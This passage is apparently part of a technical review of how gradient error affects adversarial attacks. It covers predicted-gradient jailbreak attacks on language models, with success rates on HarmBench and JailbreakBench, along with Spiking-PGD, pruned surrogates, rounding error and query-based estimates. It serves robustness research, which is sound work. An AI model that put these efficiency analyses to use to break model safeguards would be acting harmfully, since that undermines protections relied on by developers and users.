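Here μ_G and μ_H are the averages of G and H, Σ_HH is the covariance matrix of H, and Σ_GH holds the covariances between G and H. The right-hand side is a matrix times H plus a constant, which is the form the regression fits.

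One map can work for every input only if these averages and covariances are the same at every input. Ciosek and colleagues prove that they are the same when the network's first layer consists of random sines and cosines of the input. Shifting the input changes the phase of each wave, which has the same effect as rotating a pair of random coefficients. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of those coefficients, so the network has the same statistics at every input.

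A trained language model is far from this ideal. The proof averages over many random networks, whereas an attack targets a single trained one, and the paper acknowledges that training on fixed data can break the invariance. Even in the ideal case, the formula gives the average gradient and leaves an error with covariance Cov(G, G) − Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ Σ_GHᵀ, so the prediction is exact only if this covariance is zero. The paper constructs one such case, a model whose two outputs are independent mixtures of cos x and sin x. The derivatives are mixtures of the same two functions, so a fixed linear map recovers them from the outputs.

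A weaker result needs none of these assumptions. For any distribution of inputs with finite variances and an invertible Σ_HH, the same formula gives the linear map with the smallest mean squared error, but that map now depends on the distribution. Moving the input might therefore make the predictor worse on average in a real model, though it wouldn't in the ideal network, and the theory doesn't predict how much worse.

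The map probably also makes an error that more training data wouldn't remove. In these language models, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, but the gradient there also depends on later tokens, including the target reply. If the map uses only the hidden state at the same position, as the paper's description of the training suggests, it has to average over the possible continuations. The resulting error would be similar at every step, because the target reply doesn't change during an attack.

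### Success against the number of steps

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, excluding prompts on which the model complied without an attack. That left 294 prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 280 for Llama-2-7B. Brackets show 95% intervals, rounded to whole percentages. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for mistakes by the judge or variation between predictors.

| Model | Gradient | FGSM | PGD-2 | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
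|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Exact | 12.6% (9–17) | 16.5% (12–21) | 32.4% (27–38) | 35.6% (30–41) |
| Qwen3-4B | Predicted | 6.8% (4–10) | 6.5% (4–9) | 6.5% (4–9) | 3.9% (2–6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Exact | 24.5% (20–29) | 31.0% (26–36) | 59.9% (54–65) | 72.1% (67–77) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Predicted | 11.6% (8–15) | 7.5% (5–11) | 17.3% (13–22) | 18.7% (14–23) |
| Llama-2-7B | Exact | 18.6% (14–23) | 39.3% (34–45) | 41.4% (36–47) | 49.3% (43–55) |
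| Llama-2-7B | Predicted | 15.4% (11–20) | 13.6% (10–18) | 15.7% (12–20) | 15.4% (11–20) |

With exact gradients, more steps raise the success rate on every model. With predicted gradients, the success rate falls on Qwen3-4B, dips and then rises on Qwen2.5-3B, and stays flat on Llama-2-7B. The fall on Qwen3-4B, from roughly 21 successes to 12, could easily be chance. The rise on Qwen2.5-3B, from 34 successes with one step to 55 with ten, is less likely to be. If the gradient error grew during the attack, the success rate should level off or fall as steps are added, and only Qwen3-4B shows any sign of a fall.

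On Llama-2-7B, the predicted-gradient attack achieves 83% of the exact attack's success rate with one step, 35% with two and 31% with ten. On Qwen2.5-3B, the figures are 47%, 24% and 26%. Nearly all of the relative loss on these two models therefore appears within the first two steps. On Qwen3-4B, the ratio keeps falling as steps are added, from 54% to 39%, 20% and 11%, as expected if errors compound. These ratios are only a rough guide because success rates aren't proportional to the underlying score.

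A predictor could produce a flat curve without any accumulation of error. Extra steps help an exact attack because the gradient changes as the input moves. If the predictor captures the typical gradient for a prompt but misses these changes, the later steps add little. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the exact gradient is (2, 1) at the start and (0.8, −0.2) after one step. A predictor that returned (2, 1) everywhere would be exact at the start, but its attack would end at the corner (0.10, 0.10), where FGSM also ends, however many steps it took. The loss would rise by 0.10, compared with 0.30 for exact PGD. The prediction does get worse during this attack, but not because of earlier errors, since both attacks are still at the same point when the prediction first becomes wrong.

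Ciosek and colleagues devote one sentence to their theory that errors compound. Testing it would require measuring the accuracy of the predictions at each step of a multi-step attack, and they report no such measurements.

### Tuning and the second benchmark

The step size makes the curves harder to interpret. Ciosek and colleagues chose it from ε/N, 2ε/N and two fixed values, where N is the number of steps, using results at N = 5 and choosing separately for exact and predicted gradients. If they chose a fixed value, a two-step attack could travel only 40% as far as a five-step one, and a ten-step attack would use the same step size, which might be too long near a maximum. If they chose one of the formulas, the steps would shrink as N grew. This choice could have caused the dip at two steps on Qwen2.5-3B. On JailbreakBench, the second benchmark, even exact gradients did worse on that model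 with two steps than with one, which gradient error can't explain.

They also tuned the predictor and the perturbation limit to maximise successes per second with predicted gradients. That suited their purpose but favoured fast settings over accurate ones. A predictor tuned for ten-step success might have used a deeper layer or more of the extra training states.

The JailbreakBench test used 50 prompts per model. With predicted gradients, the success rates on Qwen2.5-3B were 4%, 0%, 4% and 16% for one, two, five and ten steps. The best result, at ten steps, amounts to only eight successes. On the other two models, the predicted-gradient attacks never succeeded at any step count, while exact PGD-10 succeeded on 30% of prompts for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Llama-2-7B. The paper reports intervals of zero width for these failures, because resampling failures can only produce more failures. But a true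 success rate of 6% would still give no successes in 50 prompts about one time in twenty. Since the attacks already failed with one step, the results can't show whether errors accumulate over ten.

### Speed and the cost of training

Predicted gradients do best on speed. For FGSM on Qwen3-4B, they raise the number of successful attacks per second from 0.65 to 4.11, the 532% increase reported in the abstract, but lower the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. This makes them useful for generating many adversarial examples but poorly suited to measuring robustness, because the evaluator needs to know how many prompts the attack can break.

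Multi-step attacks lose most of this advantage. Ten predicted steps take about as long as one exact step. On Qwen2.5-3B, the ten predicted steps run at 7.7 prompts per second and the exact step at 6.3. On Llama-2-7B, the rates are 4.9 and 7.4. The exact step also has a higher success rate on all three models.

In one experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, training the predictor took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the attack had to run on between 1,280 and 2,113 prompts before the predictor had saved that much time. Training on 80 prompts, with 20 extra steps from each, requires 1,680 exact gradients, so the attack has to avoid computing at least that many to break even. HarmBench's test set has only 320 prompts, so exact gradients would have been faster overall for a single one-step run over it. The break-even calculation counts attempted attacks rather than successful ones, so it ignores any difference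 in how strong the attacks are.

### A less accurate predictor that attacked better

The cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.43 quoted earlier, and the corresponding figures for sign agreement, come from that same experiment. It used one layer of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, and FGM, a one-step attack that moves along the gradient itself, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25. The figures therefore don't cover the max-norm PGD attacks in the table or the later steps of any attack.

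Ciosek and colleagues trained one gradient predictor on HarmBench prompts and another on JailbreakBench prompts, then tested both on HarmBench. The HarmBench predictor was more accurate, with a cosine similarity of 0.39 against 0.33 and sign agreement of 61.0% against 59.4%. But its attack succeeded on 12.6% of prompts, compared with 20.7% for the JailbreakBench predictor and 6.1% for exact gradients. On JailbreakBench, the more accurate predictor had the more successful attack, with a success rate of 22%, compared with 8% for exact gradients.

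Both predictors beat the exact gradient on HarmBench, so accuracy alone can't explain the results. The exact gradient gives the best direction only for a very short step, and a longer step may do better in a smoother, averaged direction. The scaling of the training gradients may also matter. Every token's gradient has length 1 in the training data, so the predictor tends to spread the change over the whole prompt, whereas the raw gradient may concentrate it on a few tokens. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the two predictors. The results also depend heavily on settings. In the main HarmBench comparison, on the same 294 prompts, FGM with predicted gradients reaches only 3.4%, while the exact attack again reaches 6.1%.

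These results make it risky to infer an attack's success from the cosine similarity of its gradients. The relationship between the two was also noisy on Llama-2-7B. If gradient accuracy predicts success this poorly after one step, a falling success rate over ten steps isn't good evidence that the gradients are becoming less accurate.

They also tested the effect of gradient quality by mixing the two kinds of gradient:

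g_mix = (1 − w)·ĝ + w·g

where g is the exact gradient and w runs from 0 to 1. They kept every other setting fixed. On Llama-2-7B with JailbreakBench, the success rate was 0% for w = 0 and 6% for both w = 0.1 and w = 1. This suggests that a small exact component can restore the attack, although 6% of 50 prompts is only three successes. The weight is also hard to interpret, because the exact gradient isn't scaled to length 1 and could dominate the mixture even at w = 0.1. Every run used a single FGSM step, so the test can't show whether errors accumulate.

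### When errors change the predictor's inputs

A predictor may do worse on inputs unlike its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. This is the most plausible way for its errors to compound in PGD. A bad prediction moves the input to a place that an exact attack wouldn't have reached. If the hidden state there is unlike the training data, the next prediction may be worse and may move the input further from the exact attack's path.

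The standard analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, such as steering a car in a racing game. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the expected number of wrong actions can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability p in situations that the expert encounters. The chance that it has made one by step t is at most about tp. After a mistake, it may be in situations it wasn't trained on, where every further action could be wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong actions can therefore reach the order of T²p, compared with Tp if a mistake had no effect on later actions.

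Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own prediction. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives 0.52 expected mistakes over 10 items and 28.7 over 100, compared with 0.1 and 1 if the program also received the correct previous item in use.

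In their remedy, DAgger, the program acts, the expert labels the situations that the program reached, and the program trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, p is the program's error rate in the situations that its own actions produce. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTp, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) re-examines the belief that plain imitation carries a quadratic penalty.

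In DAgger's terms, the exact gradient is the expert that a gradient predictor learns to imitate. The extra FGSM steps in the training procedure of Ciosek and colleagues resemble DAgger, but they appear to follow exact gradients, so they add only inputs that the expert would reach. This prepares the predictor for inputs that an attack has moved, but not for those its own errors would lead to. To follow DAgger, the researchers would have to run the attack with predicted gradients, compute exact gradients at the points it reached, and retrain.

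Parts of the comparison with imitation learning fail, however. The quadratic bound matters when mistakes are rare, because the program then performs well enough to get much worse. The gradient predictor gets around 40% of the signs wrong on the first step. If we treat each sign as an action, the bound T²p is about 40 for ten steps, which is useless because the cost per coordinate can't exceed 10. Imitation learning also counts a cost at every step, whereas an attack is judged only by its end point, and many different end points can succeed.

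Recovery is also easier in an attack. After a wrong step, the exact gradient at the new point still gives a direction that raises the score. The attack needn't return to the path it would have taken with exact gradients, although it may end at a worse maximum. The perturbation limit also keeps the input close to the original prompt, whereas a badly steered car has no such limit. The FGM results also show that disagreement with the expert isn't always a mistake.

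Some of the HarmBench results help show how sensitive the predictor is to small movements. With predicted gradients, FGSM started from a random point near each prompt succeeded on 13.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 11.6% and 15.4% without the random start. Moving to a random nearby point did not visibly hurt the attack. An attack's own steps could still hurt it more than random ones, because they change the hidden state systematically.

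### A search that checks the true loss

Ciosek and colleagues also used predicted gradients in a discrete search, which changes tokens instead of embeddings. The search uses the predicted gradient only to choose candidate changes, then computes each candidate's true loss with a forward pass and keeps the best one. Over 25 updates, this did about as well as the same search with exact gradients. On HarmBench, the success rates differed by no more than 2.2 percentage points on any of the three models, and predicted gradients did slightly better on two of them.

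So predicted gradients can work over many steps, but this experiment is not enough to determine why they worked here and failed in PGD. The search used the true loss to select every update, so a bad proposal did little harm as long as a better candidate was available. The predictor had also trained on states from earlier searches and random variations of them, which should reduce distribution shift. Either difference could explain the result. The predictor's input also differed, because it combined the hidden states of several token positions.

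The predictor may also have contributed less than the success rates suggest. The paper's random baseline did much worse than the search in every setting where the search succeeded at all, but it picks tokens at random without comparing their losses. The selection step might therefore account for most of the search's success. A fairer baseline would propose random candidates and still select among them by their true loss.

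### Predictors that keep learning

Earlier work on predicted gradients mostly avoided the problem of a fixed predictor by updating it during use. To let a network's layers train without waiting for the backward pass, Jaderberg et al. (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, attached a small model to a layer's output to predict the gradient from the layers above. The layer updated its weights immediately using this "synthetic gradient", and the small model trained on the real gradient once it became available.

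When every layer has a gradient predictor, each predictor learns from an approximate target, because the next layer computes that target using the output of its own predictor. Errors could therefore build up through the network. Jaderberg and colleagues write that, surprisingly, this "does not cause errors to compound", but their results only partly support the claim. For fully connected networks on MNIST, test error rose from 1.9% with three layers to 4.3% with six, while test error with ordinary backpropagation stayed between 1.8% and 2.0%. When the predictors also received the correct label, test error fell from 2.2% with three layers to 1.6% with six.

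They attribute the loss of accuracy without labels to underfitting, because a predictor without the label can only learn the average gradient over possible labels. Ciosek and colleagues' predictor may have a similar limitation, since its input doesn't include the target reply. Error that appears to accumulate over many layers or steps may therefore come from missing information instead.

In another test, the synthetic gradients had an average cosine similarity only slightly above zero, yet the networks still learned. In *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017) later proved that training with synthetic gradients converges for linear and deep linear models. They also found that on practical problems it produces very different internal representations from ordinary training. But errors have far more chance to cancel during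 training than during an attack. Jaderberg and colleagues trained for 500,000 iterations and kept correcting the predictor, while PGD-10 takes ten steps with a fixed predictor.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, applied a continually updated predictor to adversarial attacks. Their "meta-attacker" is a neural network that predicts an image's gradient. They trained it on gradients from several known image classifiers, then used it against a different classifier they could only query. Every three or five steps, the attack estimated part of the target's gradient at the current image by slightly changing selected pixels and comparing the outputs. It used that estimate to take a step and to refit the predictor. The steps in between used only predicted gradients, so they needed no queries for gradient estimation.

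On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, this attack made a ResNet-34 classifier misclassify 99% of images with an average of 3,268 queries. A method that estimated all its gradients from queries reached 100% but needed 25,344. Each refit used about 1,000 queries, so a typical attack took roughly ten steps, about as many as PGD-10. The meta-attacker's gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.356 with the exact ones, within the range that Ciosek and colleagues measured. A cosine of that size evidently doesn't prevent a multi-step attack from succeeding. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, the cosine was 0.225 and the success rate fell to 54%, compared with 60% for the query-based method.

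The two success rates can't be compared directly, because the models, goals and perturbations are so different. The meta-attacker also changed only the pixels with the largest gradient entries, where wrong signs may be less common, and it stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Still, refitting seems to explain much of the meta-attacker's success. On MNIST, Du and colleagues started one predictor from random weights, with no training on other classifiers, and its attack succeeded on 91.2% of images. They don't report how well a trained predictor did without refitting. The refitting steps also used fresh gradient estimates, so the benefit could come as much from those steps as from better predictions in between.

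## Experiments with a controlled amount of gradient error

Ciosek and colleagues measured the error in their predicted gradients but adjusted it only in a single-step test. Other approximations have a setting that controls the error, such as a threshold for skipping work, the share of neurons removed, or the number of queries used for each estimate. If errors compound, the same error per step should weaken a long attack more than a short one, when each is compared with an exact attack of the same length. Testing this requires varying both the error and the number of steps. Most of the experiments below kept the number of steps fixed, so they are better evidence of how much error an attack can tolerate than of whether errors accumulate.

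### Reusing a layer's old output

Hou and colleagues call their reuse attack Spiking-PGD. They first measured how much each layer's input changes from step to step in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. In a normally trained network, the input to layer 17 changed by 47% after the first attack step and by about 10% per step later. In a network trained on attacked images, the change fell from 9% to under 1%.

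The forward rule uses one threshold, ρ, for all layers. At the first step, every layer computes its output. At each later step t, each layer compares its input aₜ with its previous input aₜ₋₁. If ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖/‖aₜ‖ is at least ρ, the layer computes a new output. Otherwise, it reuses its previous output.

A reused output would otherwise give a gradient of zero on the backward pass, so Spiking-PGD uses the layer's weights to compute a substitute. A linear layer computes o = Wa, and its exact backward step multiplies the incoming gradient by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, whatever the input was. Spiking-PGD does the same multiplication for reused layers, so the substitute adds no error of its own within a linear layer. The error comes from the nonlinear parts of the network. A ReLU, for example, passes a gradient back only where its input was positive, and Spiking-PGD determines where that is from old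 values.

The paper could also be read to mean that the incoming gradient is left over from an earlier step. That would be a much rougher approximation, because in the normally trained network the gradient at seven of the 18 layers still changed by more than half per step at the end of the measurements, although the activations were changing by 10% or less.

If the first layer reuses its output, every later layer receives an unchanged input and reuses its output too, so the attack gets the same gradient as before. While this continues, each step repeats the last one, and the attack moves toward the corner of the box that FGSM would reach in one step.

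### Whether skipped changes come back

Hou and colleagues describe the forward rule in two ways, with different consequences for accumulated error. In their explanation, the rule adds only the latest change to the stored output: ôₜ = ôₜ₋₁ + W(aₜ − aₜ₋₁). In their algorithm, it computes Waₜ from scratch. They treat the two as equal, but they are equal only if the stored output was exact.

Suppose a layer doubles its input and ρ is 0.1:

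| Step | Input | Relative change | Exact output | Computing from scratch | Adding the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 7.4% | 2.16 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 6.9% | 2.32 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 17.1% | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.48 |

Both versions skip steps 2 and 3. At step 4, the published algorithm recovers everything it missed, while the additive version stays 0.32 too low and would lose more with each later skip. The published algorithm therefore doesn't carry an old error past a full computation. The correction also tends to spread, because when one layer catches up, the input to the next layer changes by a large amount at once.

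But the rule compares each input only with the one from the previous step, so the layer recomputes only if a single step changes its input enough. If an input grows by 1% per step and ρ is 2%, the layer never recomputes. By step 20, its input is 21% larger than the one that produced the stored output. The error is most likely to grow this way early in an attack, when signed steps keep moving many pixels in the same direction. Comparing each input with the one used in the last full computation would keep the mismatch below ρ.

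### What reuse costs the attack

Hou and colleagues attacked image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and plotted accuracy against computation. With the same amount of computation, Spiking-PGD was stronger than PGD and two other iterative attacks on all three datasets, and its advantage was largest when computation was limited. Hou and colleagues later added AutoAttack, which did worse than the other attacks for the same computation. Raising ρ weakened Spiking-PGD only moderately, but removing the substitute backward signal weakened it substantially. Reuse weakened the attack less when the perturbation limit was small. On two citation networks, where the attack changes links instead of pixels, Spiking-PGD beat PGD at most of the budgets tested.

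The Spiking-PGD experiments varied the number of steps only for the ordinary attacks, and used ρ to set the amount of computation for Spiking-PGD. The full budget on images was 20 exact steps, so at 30% of that budget ordinary PGD took six. Spiking-PGD took more steps with inexact gradients and still did better, which suggests that reuse errors did not compound strongly.

Spiking-PGD's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Its reported computation is the share of operations it carries out in full, and the paper doesn't specify whether this includes the backward pass. Reuse saves nothing in the backward pass, since every layer still multiplies by Wᵀ. If the figure covers only the forward pass, a reported 30% is about 65% of the total computation, enough for 13 ordinary steps.

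The exact numbers come from a different test, in which Hou and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images attacked with Spiking-PGD. Training against a weaker attack should produce a less robust classifier.

| Threshold ρ | Share of computation | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 100% | 80.2% | 48.8% |
| 0.02 | 64.7% | 80.0% | 48.6% |
| 0.025 | 45.2% | 80.5% | 48.8% |
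| 0.03 | 32.1% | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| 0.04 | 53.0% | 85.5% | 40.0% |
| 0.05 | 14.3% | 86.5% | 37.6% |

Training could skip more than half of the computation with no visible harm, but robustness fell quickly once ρ passed 0.025. The amount of computation doesn't explain the fall by itself, since ρ = 0.04 used more than ρ = 0.025 and gave a much weaker classifier. At ρ = 0.05, the unrounded share of computation used was 14.2857%, or one seventh, which is exactly what a seven-step attack would use if it computed the network once and then reused everything. If that happened, the attack used the same gradient at every step.

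Lowering ρ gradually during training helped, but the abstract's claim of comparable results with 30% of the computation is overstated. According to the paper's text, one schedule used under 30%, but the paper's table lists 44% for that schedule, with a robust accuracy of 47.5%. The schedule that used 28% reached 43.7%.

### Attacking a pruned copy

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on text classification tasks such as spam detection, and attacked the models' hidden states during training to make them more robust. Each attack took eight signed PGD steps, which account for about two-thirds of the computation in standard training of this kind. To reduce that computation, they ran PGD on a copy of the model with 25% of the neurons removed from its MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds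 of a transformer's weights. They then applied the resulting perturbation to the full model. The copy lacks the same neurons at every step, so much of its gradient error probably persists from one step to the next.

To choose neurons, He and colleagues score each one by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation, then adding up the absolute values over a small set of training texts. A neuron scores highly if it is active and the loss is sensitive to it.

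Their bound on the damage over K steps is

G₁ + … + G_K ≤ C·η·(M₁ + … + M_K) + o(Kη)

- Gₛ is the gain in the full model's loss from an exact step, minus the gain from a step using the pruned copy's gradient. Both steps start from the same point.
- η is the step size.
- Mₛ is the square root of the sum of (activation × gradient)² over the removed neurons at step s, so it measures how much the pruning left out.
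- C collects bounds on the model's weights, divided by m₀, the smallest activation among the removed neurons. It can also grow with the length of the text.
- o(Kη) covers the curvature that a straight-line approximation misses, and becomes negligible as the steps shrink.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2Kp, where K is the number of steps and p is the chance that an assumption fails. With p = 0.01, this minimum probability is 84% for eight steps and zero for 50.

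One assumption is that wrong signs reduce the first-order gain by at most a constant c times the length of the gradient error. This holds for any gradient if c = 2√d, where d is the number of coordinates. A sign can be wrong only if the error in that entry is at least as large as the entry itself, so the lost gain is at most twice the sum of the absolute errors. The assumption about m₀ is harder to accept, because pruning tends to remove neurons with small activations, and the bound becomes useless as m₀ approaches zero. The proof also treats the pruned gradient as the exact gradient with some terms deleted, which ignores how removing neurons changes every later layer.

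The right-hand side grows linearly with K, or not at all if the steps shrink so that Kη stays fixed. The bound adds up losses measured one step at a time along a single path, without comparing the endpoints of the exact and inexact attacks, so it doesn't prove that errors avoid compounding. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the gradient (1.6, −0.4) followed by an exact step gives G₁ + G₂ = −0.024, whereas the loss shortfall is −0.10.

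### How much pruning an attack can stand

He and colleagues tested how well the pruned attacks had worked as training by attacking the trained classifiers with GCG, a search that adds ten tokens to the text and improves them one at a time. GCG ran on the full model, so a low success rate for GCG means that the pruned attacks had trained the classifiers well. These results are for Pythia-1.4B, with 100 texts per test. IMDB is a set of film reviews, and EnronSpam is a set of emails.

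| Neurons removed | Chosen by | GCG success, IMDB | GCG success, EnronSpam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | Activation × gradient | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | Activation × gradient | 89% | 76% |
| 75% | Activation × gradient | 95% | – |
| 25% | Random choice | 95% | – |
| 25% | Difference in activation between classes | 97% | – |

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 97% and 96% of texts. At 50% pruning, the training had little benefit on IMDB. With only 100 texts, the rise from 26% to 33% could be chance. The fall to 8% on EnronSpam is too large to be explained by the sampling of texts, but it could reflect differences between training runs. He and colleagues suggest that pruning removed noisy neurons on EnronSpam and gave a cleaner direction.

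The choice of which neurons to remove mattered as much as the number removed. Removing a random quarter of the neurons was as harmful as removing three-quarters by score. Under the bound, removing a random quarter leaves Mₛ at about half the value it would have if every neuron were removed, because the squared terms shrink to a quarter. Selecting by score mostly removes neurons that contribute little. In practice, it kept more neurons in the early and middle layers.

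Pruning by 25% cut the computation per training step by about 20%. The complete method, which also trains a small correction to the hidden states instead of the whole model, saved 29.6% on average compared with standard training. However, GCG's success rate on IMDB rose from 2% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 10% to 26% for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 14% to 33% for Pythia-1.4B. On Pythia-1.4B, training the correction instead of the whole model accounts for 12 of the 19 extra percentage points, and pruning accounts for the other seven.

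He and colleagues didn't vary the number of PGD steps. They judged each attack by the classifier it helped to train, so their results don't directly measure the attack's shortfall in loss. The jump between 25% and 50% pruning could come from a poor direction at every step, without error accumulating across steps.

### Rounding when the model is very confident

Even a gradient computed from an exact formula contains some error, because computers store numbers with limited precision. This error is usually tiny, but it can change the direction of a cross-entropy gradient when the model gives its predicted class a probability very close to 1.

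Suppose a classifier has two classes and gives logits of 20 to the correct one and 0 to the other. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p₂ = 1/(1 + e²⁰) ≈ 2.06 × 10⁻⁹, and p₁ = 1 − p₂

The derivative of the loss is p₁ − 1 for the first logit and p₂ for the second, so the exact values are −2.06 × 10⁻⁹ and +2.06 × 10⁻⁹. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores p₁ as exactly 1 and the derivative for the first logit becomes zero. The derivative for the second logit remains nonzero because the format can represent very small numbers near zero.

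If a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong one at a rate of 1, its exact gradient entry is 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ × (1 − 3), which is negative. The computed entry is 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ × 1, which is positive, so a signed attack moves the pixel by the full α in the wrong direction. The computed gradient keeps the term for raising the wrong logit but loses the term for lowering the correct one.

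With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax probability of the correct class, p₁, rounds to 1 when the gap between the logits exceeds about 17.3, and its part of the gradient becomes zero. If the softmax is computed in a 16-bit format, this happens at a gap of about 8.3. At a gap of about 104 in 32 bits, the other class's probability, p₂, underflows to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and the attack doesn't change the input.

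Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors*, proposed a simple repair, which they call MIFPE. It divides all the logits by the gap between the two largest before computing the loss. The gap becomes 1, so in the example p₂ becomes 0.27 and rounding no longer matters. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this gap of 1 with a value t that they recompute at every step. While the model is still correct, they bound the relative error by

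δ ≤ ε_max / |c(1 − p₁)·∇(z₂ − z₁)|

where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits, c is t divided by their gap, p₁ is the top probability after scaling, and ε_max is the rounding limit, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers. The best t makes c(1 − p₁) as large as possible.

For two classes, the best t is 1.28, but the simpler choice of 1 gives 97% of the maximum. With nine wrong classes tied for second place, the best t is 2.10, and a value of 1 gives 70% of the maximum. Such differences can hardly matter when the rounding limit is about one part in ten million. On 15 CIFAR-10 models under max-norm attack, the new choice of t lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with the old one.

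The original scaling made a larger difference. On 14 of those models, it lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.45 to 3.18 points compared with ordinary cross-entropy. On the remaining model, a defence called neural level sets, accuracy was 79.1% under the ordinary attack and 40.2% under the scaled one. The C&W loss, which uses the logits without exponentials, gave 40.1%. On five MNIST models, the new version changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

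Rounding is a convincing explanation for the neural level sets result, because both repairs avoid very small softmax probabilities and both close almost the entire gap. It is less convincing for the other models, because with more than two classes, scaling also changes how much weight the loss gives to each wrong class, which would change the gradient's direction even without rounding. On three of the CIFAR-10 models, the scaled loss made the attack stronger than ordinary cross-entropy did, but the C&W loss made it weaker. Running the same cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would separate the effect of rounding from the effect of the changed weights.

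Yu and colleagues analyse a single step, reasoning that every step follows the same procedure, and use 100 steps in all their experiments. Their results therefore don't test whether error accumulates. If anything, rounding error should shrink during a successful attack, since it is worst when the model is most confident and each successful step lowers that confidence. But if the first few steps fail to lower it, the same gradient signs may stay wrong and the attack can remain stuck. This persistent error would make the curve of success against number of steps flat from the start.

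### Attacks with deliberately damaged signs

The most direct way to control gradient error is to compute the exact gradient and then corrupt it. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2019) did this in *Prior Convictions*, a paper on query-based attacks. They kept a chosen share of the signs in an FGSM step and set the rest at random, then attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 0.05. With 20% of the signs kept, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of the images.

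Random signs are right half the time, so keeping 20% of the signs and randomizing the rest gives a sign agreement of about 60%, close to what Ciosek and colleagues measured for predicted gradients. If the loss were linear and the kept signs were chosen at random, the step would raise the loss 20% as much as an exact step would, which is equivalent to an exact step with a limit of 0.01. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers often fail under changes of that size. The high success rate is therefore a sign of a fragile model, and the same gradient error could be far more serious on a robust one.

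*Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020) reports a similar test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Keeping the signs of the largest 30% of gradient entries was enough for a misclassification rate of about 70%. It matters a lot which signs are correct. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% supply 58% of the possible gain on a linear loss and a random 30% supply only 30%, although sign agreement is about 65% in both cases.

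Both tests used a single step. They show that one very inaccurate step can be enough to fool an undefended model, but not whether the damage would repeat at each step or whether a new random draw might undo it.

He and colleagues also tested an attack that uses no gradient. It replaces ten added tokens with random ones up to 500 times, checks the true output each time, and stops at the first success. On undefended IMDB classifiers, it succeeded on 73% to 98% of texts, compared with 97% to 99% for GCG. On EnronSpam, it succeeded on 55% of texts against Pythia-1.4B, compared with 96% for GCG. Checking the output can evidently make up for much gradient error when a model is easy to fool. This supports the suspicion, raised by the discrete search of Ciosek and colleagues, that much of an attack's success can come from how it selects among candidates.

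### Estimating gradients from queries

The simplest way to estimate a gradient from queries is to change one coordinate at a time by a small amount σ in each direction and divide the difference in loss by 2σ. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 coordinates, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) change all coordinates at once. Each draws n random directions uⱼ and averages

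[(f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)) / 2σ] · uⱼ

over them, at a cost of 2n queries. NES draws the entries of uⱼ from a normal distribution, and the common form of SPSA sets each to +1 or −1 at random. If the loss is linear, the fraction equals uⱼ·g, where g is the exact gradient. The average of (uⱼ·g)uⱼ over all possible directions is g, so the estimate has no bias. The same holds for a quadratic loss, because the curvature terms at x + σuⱼ and x − σuⱼ cancel. For other smooth losses, a bias proportional to σ² remains. Making σ extremely small doesn't help, since the two losses then differ by less than the rounding error.

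The variance, however, is very large. The mean squared error is (d + 1)‖g‖²/n for NES and (d − 1)‖g‖²/n for SPSA, so the cosine similarity is about √(n/(n + d)). With 100 queries per step, n is 50 and the cosine similarity is 0.018. Reaching 0.4 in a single estimate would take about 57,000 queries.

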